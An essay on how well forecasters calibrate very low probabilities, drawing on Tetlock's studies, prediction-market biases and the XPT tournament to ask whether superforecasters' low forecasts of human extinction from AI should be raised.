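The best-known count of this kind is in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which analysed 82,361 predictions by 284 experts. According to a review of its sequel, *Superforecasting*, events that the experts gave little or no chance happened about 15% of the time, and events they called sure failed to happen about 27% of the time.

As Collins describes in *Expert Political Judgment*, a typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position, and experts rated each on a coarse scale from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. Someone who thought an outcome had a 4% chance had to choose between 0% and 10%, so a zero could mean anything up to about 5%. If "little or no chance" means a rating of zero, the 15% that happened is still at least three times too many. If it also covers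 ratings of one, some experts may have meant as much as 15%, and the excess is smaller.

Tetlock's experts were most overconfident about long-term outcomes in their own fields, the questions that most resemble forecasts for 2100. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) report in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that the experts' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 12 percentage points on average, by over 20 points on those long-term questions, and by only about three points on short-term outcomes outside their fields. These figures are averages over all levels of confidence, not just the extremes.

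Moore and colleagues' own data are 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 Good Judgment Project volunteers made on 344 questions. The researchers checked how often the outcome that a volunteer thought most likely occurred. On average, the volunteers were 65.4% sure and were right 63.3% of the time, which is about as well calibrated as professional weather forecasters. They did worse when nearly certain. When they were 95% sure, they were right 90% of the time, so the alternatives happened twice as often as the 5% they had forecast. They were completely certain in 7.8% of forecasts, or about 38,600, and in 16% of those, something they had ruled out happened.

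Those 38,600 forecasts concern at most 344 outcomes, so a single surprise could produce hundreds of misses. But even if they were only as informative as 344 independent forecasts, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, far too small to explain 16%.

The choice of questions may be part of the explanation. IARPA, the agency that ran the tournament, tried to leave out any event it thought had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance, so a volunteer who said 0% was contradicting the people who had picked the question. Some volunteers may also have been gambling, stating 0% without believing it in the hope of finishing first on the leaderboard. The volunteers' extreme forecasts were least accurate soon after a question opened, and Moore and colleagues compare these forecasts to a batter swinging for a home run.

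The failure rate depends on the questions as well as on the forecasters. If the tournament had included thousands of questions about absurd events, the volunteers would have correctly ruled them out, and the forecasts they made with certainty would have looked almost perfect. Recalibrating every 0% forecast to 16% would give each of those absurd events a 16% chance.

An hour of training in probability reduced the volunteers' overconfidence from 4.3 points to 2.0 among people working alone, and from 2.8 points to 0.7 among people working in teams. Superforecasters had better records than these volunteers, so their forecasts probably left less error unaccounted for on short-range political questions. But Moore and colleagues left them out of the analysis for the second and third years, so the 16% doesn't measure how often superforecasters were wrong.

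Metaculus users as a group have been underconfident instead, though only slightly since 2020. At low probabilities, a limit on what users can enter could make them look underconfident even if they aren't. Analysts compared pooling rules on 847 resolved Metaculus questions, which had no forecasts below 1%. Suppose a site accepts nothing lower than 1%, and half the forecasts it records at 1% come from people who believe 1% and half from people who believe 0.1%. If all of them are right, these events will happen 0.55% of the time, and the forecasters will look underconfident. Tetlock's scale made forecasters look overconfident because it turned small probabilities into zeros.

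### Prices in prediction markets

A contract in a prediction market pays a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people often read a price of 5 cents as a probability of 5%. A price combines the opinions of many traders, so it can be used to test a pooled forecast. Prices tend to overstate the chances of unlikely events, which is the opposite of the error made by Tetlock's experts and the Good Judgment volunteers. Gamblers often pay too much for unlikely outcomes, which economists call the favourite-longshot bias. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites a classic study of more than 20,000 horse races in which the betting exaggerated the chances of unlikely winners.

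The same pattern appears on Kalshi, a licensed prediction market in the United States. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reports that, among more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts, cheap ones won far less often than their buyers needed to break even after fees. Heavy losses after fees don't prove that prices were too high, because the fees can cause part of the losses. *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (Whelan, 2023) models a market where prices equal the true probabilities until a fee on winnings is added. The fee generally pushes the prices of unlikely outcomes below their true probabilities, yet buyers of those outcomes still lose a larger share of their money than buyers of likely ones.

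*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) compares what buyers paid, excluding fees, with what their contracts eventually paid out, using 588 million trades on Polymarket, another large prediction market. If contracts bought at price q win with frequency f, the average return is f/q − 1, so the return on low-priced contracts can be used to estimate roughly how often they win.

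| How the researchers weighted purchases below 10 cents | Average return | Implied frequency of events priced at 5 cents |
|---|---|---|
| By dollars spent | −19.35% | 4.0% |
| Every contract equally | −6.30% | 4.7% |
| Every group of related contracts equally | +4.09% | 5.2% |

The sign changes because Polymarket groups related contracts. The group for the 2024 presidential election, for example, had a separate contract for each candidate. At most one could win, so these contracts were not independent tests of the market's low prices. Groups with many contracts tended to have lower returns on long shots, and they dominate the result when every contract has equal weight. The loss per dollar spent is the largest of the three figures, but its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

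The bias also varies by subject. On Polymarket, bets on long shots lost money in politics and cryptocurrency but made money in sports. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites earlier studies that found the opposite bias in betting on American baseball and ice hockey.

Prices for unlikely events can be too high even if traders don't overestimate the probabilities. Some people enjoy a small chance of a large win, and others can find it unattractive to bet against them. A trader who thinks a 5-cent contract is worth 3 cents can buy the opposite side for 95 cents, but her expected gain is only about 2%. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) lists attitudes to risk, misjudged probabilities, unequal information and market design as possible causes, and warns against assuming any of them without evidence from the particular market. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the losses were no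 smaller where betting against long shots tied up less cash, which is evidence against a simple version of the explanation that such bets are too costly.

Market prices therefore give no general reason to raise low pooled forecasts. If the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast for extinction were too high by the same proportion as the largest estimate of overpricing on Polymarket, the right figure would be about 0.31%. The comparison is loose, since two-thirds of the Polymarket purchases were about cryptocurrencies and none were about extinction.

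### Why forecasts below 1% are hard to check

All these counts concern probabilities of several percent, or forecasts of zero. To check a forecast like 0.38%, a researcher needs far more questions. Suppose that n independent events, each with a true probability of p, all fail to happen. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, which gives

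n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a forecaster gave 0.4% to 300 events and none of them happened, a reader could be fairly sure that the true rate was below 1%, but not that it was as low as 0.4%. That would take about 750 events, none of which happened.

Errors are also hard to detect. With 750 questions, about three events should happen if 0.4% is right, and seven or eight if the truth is 1%. But when three are expected, five or six can easily happen by luck. A researcher who declares the forecasts too low only when at least seven events happen will wrongly fault an accurate forecaster about 3% of the time, and will miss a forecaster whose probabilities are 2.5 times too low nearly 40% of the time.

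The questions must also be independent. Twenty questions about whether different banks will fail this year, for example, could all depend on whether a single financial crisis happens. The Good Judgment Project's 344 questions would be too few for this test even if IARPA had chosen only rare events.

Scoring rules do little to expose such errors. If the true probability is 1% and a forecaster says 0.4%, she adds only (0.01 − 0.004)² = 0.000036 to her expected Brier score. The logarithmic score, which penalises her by minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, is more sensitive to small probabilities. The expected cost of the same error is

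0.01 × ln(0.01/0.004) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.996) ≈ 0.003

Both losses in score are tiny compared with the effect of luck. If the event happens, the log penalty is 5.5 for the forecaster who said 0.4% and 4.6 for one who said 1%. If it doesn't, the forecaster who said 0.4% scores slightly better, even though she was wrong about the risk. If both answer the same questions, the more accurate forecaster needs roughly 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of being ahead on the Brier score, and about 2,250 on the log score.

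Superforecasters make finer distinctions than many critics of numerical forecasts expect. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report that rounding superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10% made their Brier scores significantly worse, so the exact numbers contained information. A larger analysis, of more than 750,000 forecasts, tested scales with 2 to 101 categories. Even the finest of these has steps of about one percentage point, too wide to separate 0.4% from 1%.

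### Narayanan and Kapoor's critique

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these difficulties rule out using extinction forecasts in policy. They say a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by pointing to how often similar things have happened, deducing the probability from a trusted model, or asking him to trust her judgment. Insurers can count car accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with the record of small impacts. Extinction from AI has no close precedents and no comparable theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgment, and the usual reason to trust someone's judgment is a good track record.

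Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't justify trusting a forecaster's probability of extinction from AI. If someone who is very good at predicting elections predicts that aliens will land within a year, her record on elections is no reason to believe her. They consider extinction from AI just as unlike the events forecasters have been scored on. Extinction is also a rare event, and it is hard to tell from scores who overestimates the probability of rare events.

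They support the last point with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she reports a one in a million risk as 1%. Each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of a better log score than G, or a trillion for a better Brier score.

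These numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions. One of them may draw events that are harder to predict, and this luck hides the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, they would get identical scores on every event with a probability of 1% or more, and most of the luck would cancel out. They would then need roughly 100,000 questions under either rule, of which about 1,000 would have true probabilities below 1%. A tournament that asked only about these rare events could start with those 1,000. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling this kind of exaggeration empirically undetectable, although existing tournaments were not designed to detect it. Their argument about aliens is unaffected, because even a thousand resolved questions about rare storms and coups might be little evidence of anyone's skill at forecasting extinction.

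Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring pushes low forecasts upwards. Under the log score, a forecaster who says 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, which no later success can offset. They conclude that a forecaster who is unsure of the probability should choose the higher end of her range. More precisely, they say in a footnote that scoring rules reward her for reporting the mean of her range, though her "true belief" might be closer to the median.

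Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 3%. The median is 0.01% and the mean is

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.309%

By the law of total probability, her probability for the event is 0.309%. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the difference between the two figures as a possible source of inflation, but here the difference is the allowance for error that an argument-flaw floor is meant to supply. A forecaster who responds to the scoring rule this way has already made that allowance. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people respond this precisely when the outcome is decades away.

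They list several more reasons why forecasts of AI risk may be too high, including that people who already worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They mention that there are also reasons why forecasts may be too low, but don't pursue them because they place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI development. This may be a fair rule for policy debates, but we can't tell from their list whether forecasts should be raised or lowered.

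The essay soon drew several replies. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the site that published it, Aryeh Englander wrote that if forecasts are unreliable, nobody can be confident that the risk is low either, so policies should work whether the risk turns out to be high or negligible. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology. Bayesians regard a probability as a degree of belief, which someone can hold without any record of similar events. This justifies forecasters in having a probability of their own, but doesn't give readers a reason to adopt it.

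In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), a product manager at Metaculus, argued that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events are useful, including for policy. According to a summary of her essay, one advantage is accountability, because observers can track who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasters can show skill at predicting AI milestones, but disagree with her about whether that skill carries over to predicting extinction.

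In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) takes a middle position. He agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risk from AI and accepts that experts' subjective judgment may be the best evidence available, but he recommends expressing uncertainty in other ways alongside probabilities.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about track records, readers can't tell from past scores whether a forecast of 0.38% is accurate, so they also can't use those scores to decide whether to correct it to 1% or 0.01%.

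### The XPT's near-term questions

The XPT provides a small test of the same people who forecast extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, on subjects including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall and that both groups underestimated AI progress.

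The questions on AI included three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts). Another question was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

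| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four. They plainly weren't, because faster progress in language models would raise the scores on every benchmark. If one cause could produce all four results, their joint probability could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four individual probabilities. The results therefore look more like one mistake about the pace of progress, affecting all four questions, than four separate mistakes.

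Most of the crowd seem to have made this mistake, so it is a good candidate for a shared error. Both groups' forecasts were too low, so pooling them would also have produced a forecast that was too low. Pooling did help across the whole set of questions. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat an algorithm that extended current trends.

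On climate technology, both groups instead expected too much change. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The two groups shared these errors too, but adjusting their forecasts by a rule such as "forecasters underestimate change" would have made the errors larger.

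Some evidence also suggests that participants overestimated the probability of rare events. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat an algorithm that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about low-probability events that didn't occur. This evidence is weak because few questions have resolved. If ten independent events each have a 5% probability, there is a 60% chance that none happens, in which case someone who said 0% every time will outscore someone who correctly said 5%.

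The same caution applies to the 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad, which stands out because the event happened and was a surprise. If forecasters had correctly given 2.3% to each of 38 independent events, there would be a 59% chance that at least one happened. A fair test has to count all the low forecasts, including those for events that didn't occur.

The superforecasters were surprised on all four AI questions, which supports treating the results as a real error. This suggests that e, the chance of an error their forecasts didn't already allow for, was well above zero for their assumptions about AI progress. Correcting a forecast of extinction also requires r, the probability of extinction if those assumptions are wrong, and benchmark scores don't provide it.

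Suppose a forecaster reached 0.38% by multiplying together the chance that very powerful AI arrives by 2100 and the chance that it then causes extinction. Learning that progress is faster than she thought could raise her chance of arrival to 100% at most. That would raise her forecast to 0.42% if she had put the chance of arrival at 90%, or to 1.52% if she had put it at 25%. Both results assume that the risk from powerful AI doesn't depend on when it arrives. Faster progress might increase that risk by leaving less time for safety work, but a score on MATH doesn't measure this, or whether people could keep control of such systems.

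Most of the AI questions also tested moderate probabilities. Someone who says 9.3% when she should have said 30% has made a large mistake, but it doesn't show how she treats events she considers nearly impossible. Karger and colleagues had said before the tournament that good proxies for long-run outcomes were hard to find, and its results support them. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their forecasts of long-term risks. The most accurate participants didn't consistently give higher risks of extinction. If they had, that would have been some reason to raise the median.

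A question that resolves in 2030 comes closer to testing a low forecast about AI. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, the log penalty will be 4.6 for the superforecasters' forecast and 2.4 for the experts'. If he doesn't, both forecasts will remain plausible, since even the experts' forecast implies a 91% chance that he won't.

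## Forecasts of human extinction from AI and the dispute over raising them

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, and participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They made their own forecasts, exchanged arguments in teams and changed their numbers if the arguments persuaded them. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, says the organisers encouraged effort on the long-run questions by rewarding participants for predicting each other's answers (reciprocal scoring) and by offering prizes for good written explanations.

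The extinction question covered any outcome in which AI wiped out humanity or reduced the population below 5,000. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
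| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million. If a reader thinks there is a 1% chance of an error the forecasters haven't allowed for, and a 0.1% risk of extinction if there is one, adding that risk would raise the 2030 forecast elevenfold but leave the 2100 forecast almost unchanged. The case for putting a floor under these forecasts is therefore much stronger for 2030 than for 2100.

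Individual forecasts varied widely. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, converts 163 participants' forecasts of extinction from AI into yearly risks. Converted back into total risks up to 2100, the middle 90% of nonzero forecasts range from about one in a million to 37%, and the lowest nonzero forecast is one in 100 billion. Seven participants, six of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero, which left no room for error unless they were rounding.

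When forecasts are this spread out, the pooled estimate depends heavily on the pooling rule. For experts and superforecasters together, excluding zeros, the median is about 1% and the geometric mean of odds is about 0.4%, while the average yearly risk is equivalent to about 9% by 2100.

### Checking the numbers against each other

The superforecasters' median forecasts for separate causes of extinction by 2100 were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear weapons, 0.012% for pathogens (in a later survey) and 0.0043% for other natural events. These add up to 0.47%, but their median was 1% when they were asked directly about extinction from any cause.

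Medians from separate questions don't have to add up, even if each person's answers do. But the gap is the opposite of what support theory predicts, which is that people assign more probability to a list of causes than to the whole. The superforecasters may have been allowing for causes that no question named. If so, that allowance is in their total, and it doesn't show whether the 0.38% allows for ways AI could cause extinction that nobody has thought of.

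The forecasts are now four years old, and AI has since progressed faster than the superforecasters predicted. A survey after the tournament gives an idea of how much that matters for their extinction forecasts. The 78 superforecasters in the comparison had given a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. Their median was 1% when they were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound transformation.

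Someone who held both views could give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 22.5%, because 22.5% of 1% is 0.225%. A reader who accepts the 1% but thinks AGI by 2070 is 80% likely should put the risk of extinction at 0.8% or more. This correction has an advantage over a general floor because it addresses one identifiable assumption and uses the forecasters' own estimate of the risk if that assumption is wrong. It is only approximate, because the two medians may not match any one person's views and the later survey didn't define extinction.

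Another of Hadshar's results points towards lower numbers. The 16 superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers had a median forecast of 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The five AI experts who were best at this had a median of 0.24%, against 3% for all AI experts. Some evidence links this skill to accuracy on short-range questions. But superforecasters outperformed experts at it only because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

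### The same question as a percentage and as odds

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median forecasts were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. In a follow-up with the same sample, they first showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). People then gave their forecasts by filling in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than in the first survey.

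A stable allowance for error should not change like this, because the wording of a question does not affect how likely someone is to have misjudged the danger. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 1% chance that she is badly wrong about AI, and a 1% risk of extinction if she is. She should put the risk of extinction at 1 in 10,000 or higher in either format. To answer 1 in 30 million while still assuming a 1% risk if she is wrong, she would have to put her chance of being badly wrong at 1 in 300,000, the same as her chance of dying from lightning.

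Most respondents probably had no settled probability in mind. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results suggested that some people want to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" and choose whatever number conveys this in the format they see. An answer of 1% or 2% sounds low, and so do odds like a lottery's. If so, neither answer is an all-things-considered credence, and a reader can't tell from either how much doubt the person had included.

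The follow-up also changed both the format and the examples. Seeing a list of very rare events may have lowered the answers by itself. Another commenter proposed separating the two effects by showing one group the rare events as percentages and another group odds with more familiar examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The first commenter agreed but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answer by three orders of magnitude instead of nearly six, 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000.

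The superforecasters' other answers make such a large effect less likely. They gave a median of 0.0001% for 2030 in percentage format, so percentages evidently didn't confine them to numbers between 1 and 99. But even a threefold effect would matter, since it could turn 0.38% into 0.13% or 1.1%, a change as large as many of the corrections people argue about. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* lists better ways of eliciting low probabilities among five topics for the institute's later research.

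### Eight weeks of argument

During the tournament, the experts and superforecasters hardly changed each other's minds. In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with a smaller group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, a procedure in which opponents must represent each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

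The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants from both groups read background material, debated on a forum and held video calls in pairs, where each had to summarise the other's position.

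They forecast how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
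| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Some of this small movement had little to do with the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk.

Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) suggested that many XPT participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, might not have been enough to absorb them. The sceptics in the second project had much more time and could summarise the other side's case well, yet their median stayed close to 0.1%. This is evidence against Alexander's explanation, but the institute had chosen these people partly because they still gave low forecasts after the XPT, so other superforecasters might have moved further.

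The sceptics' mean forecast was nearly four times their median. Reporting the mean instead of the median would raise their forecast as much as correcting it for errors it doesn't already allow for, with e = 3.4% and r = 10%.

Despite their different headline forecasts, the two groups gave similar answers to some other questions about AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and concerned participants 40%, that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years.

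The two groups disagreed mainly about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also thought killing everyone would be very hard. They gave a median 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe. The concerned group gave a 32% chance of deaths on that scale.

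So the sceptics' low forecast depends mostly on their beliefs that even very capable AI would take a long time to gain power over people, and that some people would survive if it turned against them. It doesn't depend on AI remaining weak this century. A search for errors the sceptics might share should therefore examine those two beliefs.

### What forecasters wrote about being wrong

The XPT teams summarized their members' arguments, and Hadshar quotes many of them. Forecasters with low estimates often argued that extinction would be logistically difficult, because an AI would have to find people on small islands, in jungle villages and across the Sahara. The AI would have little reason to do this, they argued, since those people would pose no threat to it. If only 5,000 people survived, the answer would still be "no extinction".

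Some teams recorded objections to this sort of reasoning. One reported the counter-argument that AGI could develop technologies nobody has yet thought of, which is a reason to distrust any list of obstacles. A forecaster on another team wrote that to believe general AI is still far away, a person would have to be "very confident on their model of general intelligence". Both are arguments for giving weight to possible mistakes, and forecasters on those teams could read them before settling on a number.

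In other cases, teams treated uncertainty as a reason for a lower forecast. One team argued that the field's extreme uncertainty and lack of real experts justified giving less weight to people who expect AGI soon. Another pointed to a history of over-optimistic predictions by AI experts and enthusiasts. These forecasters seem to start from the view that the world changes slowly, so doubting the arguments about AI brings them back to a low forecast.

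In the adversarial collaboration, one sceptic called long-term forecasts of this kind "very unreliable", and a concerned participant described a forecast as a very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate. The experiments on commuting times suggest that such remarks are weak evidence about whether the forecasts already allow for flawed reasoning.

One concerned participant went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, writing, "I did not really include this as part of my original model". The question asked for an overall probability, but the 21% was partly conditional on a model that left out something important. This omission made the forecast too high. It is only one case, but it shows that high forecasts can also fail to allow for flaws in the reasoning behind them.

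### Whether to raise the low forecasts

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT, thought his fellow superforecasters were too sceptical about AI. Many of them suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues note that he also admitted he had been unprepared to explain why he considered AI underhyped. If he is right about the others, most of them shared an error about the pace of progress, which is a stronger reason to raise their forecast than the general fact that people make mistakes.

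The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell makes a more general argument. Suppose one model deserves 99% credence and implies that little is at stake, while another deserves the remaining 1% and implies that the stakes are enormous. The expected stakes are then still very high. The argument-flaw floor applies the same reasoning to the probability of disaster instead of the size of the stakes.

David Thorstad (2025), in *The nontrivial probability gambit*, objects to this way of arguing. He and Yetter-Chappell were debating the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall dramatically and stay low for a very long time. Thorstad considers the hypothesis implausible to begin with and poorly supported by evidence. He complains that instead of supplying evidence, its defenders say it surely deserves some nontrivial probability, such as 1%, and that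 this is enough for their conclusion.

Thorstad replies that anyone can invent claims with enormous stakes. In his "time of carols" hypothesis, everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He is willing to put its probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Inventing a rival hypothesis about a happy future would not answer it, because the only useful response is to argue about how plausible each claim is. He adds that most strong claims about the distant future must have very low probabilities, since they contradict one another. No more than a hundred incompatible claims can each have a probability of 1%. Using the gambit repeatedly also makes the combined probability very small. If an argument needs three independent assumptions and each gets 1%, the chance that all three hold is one in a million.

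Yetter-Chappell answered in a comment that his 1% was only an illustration for people whose starting views are close to his, and that he had been explaining how expected value works. He accused Thorstad of dismissing the hypothesis just because the case for it was inconclusive. He also thought the carols scenario was far less credible than the time of perils.

Thorstad's objection applies more to the second part of an argument-flaw floor than to the first. The first part, that someone's reasoning about AI contains a serious mistake, is not a strong claim about the future, and the record of failed arguments makes it easy to assign it a probability of a few percent. The second part, that the risk of extinction is 10% if the reasoning does contain such a mistake, is a much stronger claim. A reader who chooses 10% because it sounds modest is making the move Thorstad criticises.

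There is some evidence about that second number for AI, including the experts' 3% and the sceptics' 30% for severe harm over a thousand years. But Thorstad thinks the claim that AI poses a significant near-term risk lacks sufficient support, so he would not simply accept the experts' figure.

On the other hand, "AI causes extinction" covers every route by which AI could do so, including routes nobody has described. It is much less specific than a story about carols, so the argument that detailed claims must have tiny probabilities applies less well to it. Very low estimates also need a defence. In 2021 Thorstad put the risk of catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. If he allowed even a 1% chance of a serious mistake in his reasoning, he would have to put the risk given such a mistake at no more than 0.002%. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the weakness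 of the other side's arguments.

Other critics think the high estimates need correcting. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. The commenter added that if such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good predictive records, that is a very strong sign that it isn't good enough to be an exception. On this view, allowing for flawed reasoning should mostly lower the concerned group's 20% estimate.

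That criticism assumes that the argument for danger is the one with many steps. According to another commenter, the concerned group began the summary of its position by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. If so, the argument for safety is the one with many steps, and a mistake at any of them could leave people in danger. Whether doubt should raise or lower a forecast therefore depends partly on which outcome takes more steps to argue for, and the two groups disagree about that too.

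The experts in the XPT may also have been more worried than experts in general. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a prominent concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter on the institute's announcement reported that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the remaining experts may have been unusually committed to the subject. The background material for the AI question could also have influenced people, because four of the seven earlier estimates it listed were exactly 5%. However, both groups saw this list, and the superforecasters' median was still far below 5%.

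The remaining possibility is that the 0.38% already includes the superforecasters' doubts. Rosenberg and colleagues report that many sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One described the risk as "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". People who reported only what their favourite argument implied would probably not describe their numbers this way.

A comparison with natural disasters supports this reading. The superforecasters gave a 0.0043% chance of extinction from non-pandemic natural events, which have a long geological record. Their figure for AI, 0.38%, was nearly 90 times as high. If they had fully trusted the argument that an AI couldn't reach everyone, they would have had little reason to choose such a high figure. Some of the 0.38% probably reflects the possibility that the argument is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show whether they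 allowed enough for it.

Ezra Karger, who led the XPT research, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that both groups might be wrong, but that their forecasts give people a common starting point for explaining why they are more or less worried.

### A consistency test

A forecaster can test her own number without settling any of this. Suppose she grants a 5% chance that she is seriously wrong about AI and a 10% risk of extinction by 2100 if she is. She has then committed herself to at least

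0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

and can't consistently forecast 0.38%. In general, someone who forecasts q and puts the chance of being wrong at w can't think the risk in that case is higher than q/w. Here w covers every serious mistake, including those she has already allowed for. The table shows the highest risk she can accept.

| Forecast | 1% chance of being wrong | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
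| 3% (AI experts, extinction by 2100) | no limit | 60% | 15% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, extinction by 2100) | 38% | 7.6% | 1.9% |
| 0.12% (sceptics, existential catastrophe by 2100) | 12% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.0001% (superforecasters, extinction by 2030) | 0.01% | 0.002% | 0.0005% |

If her numbers fail the test, she has to change at least one of them, but not necessarily the forecast. She may decide that 5% or 10% was too high. The test also avoids double counting, because it adds nothing to her forecast and only checks whether the forecast is high enough to account for her stated doubts.

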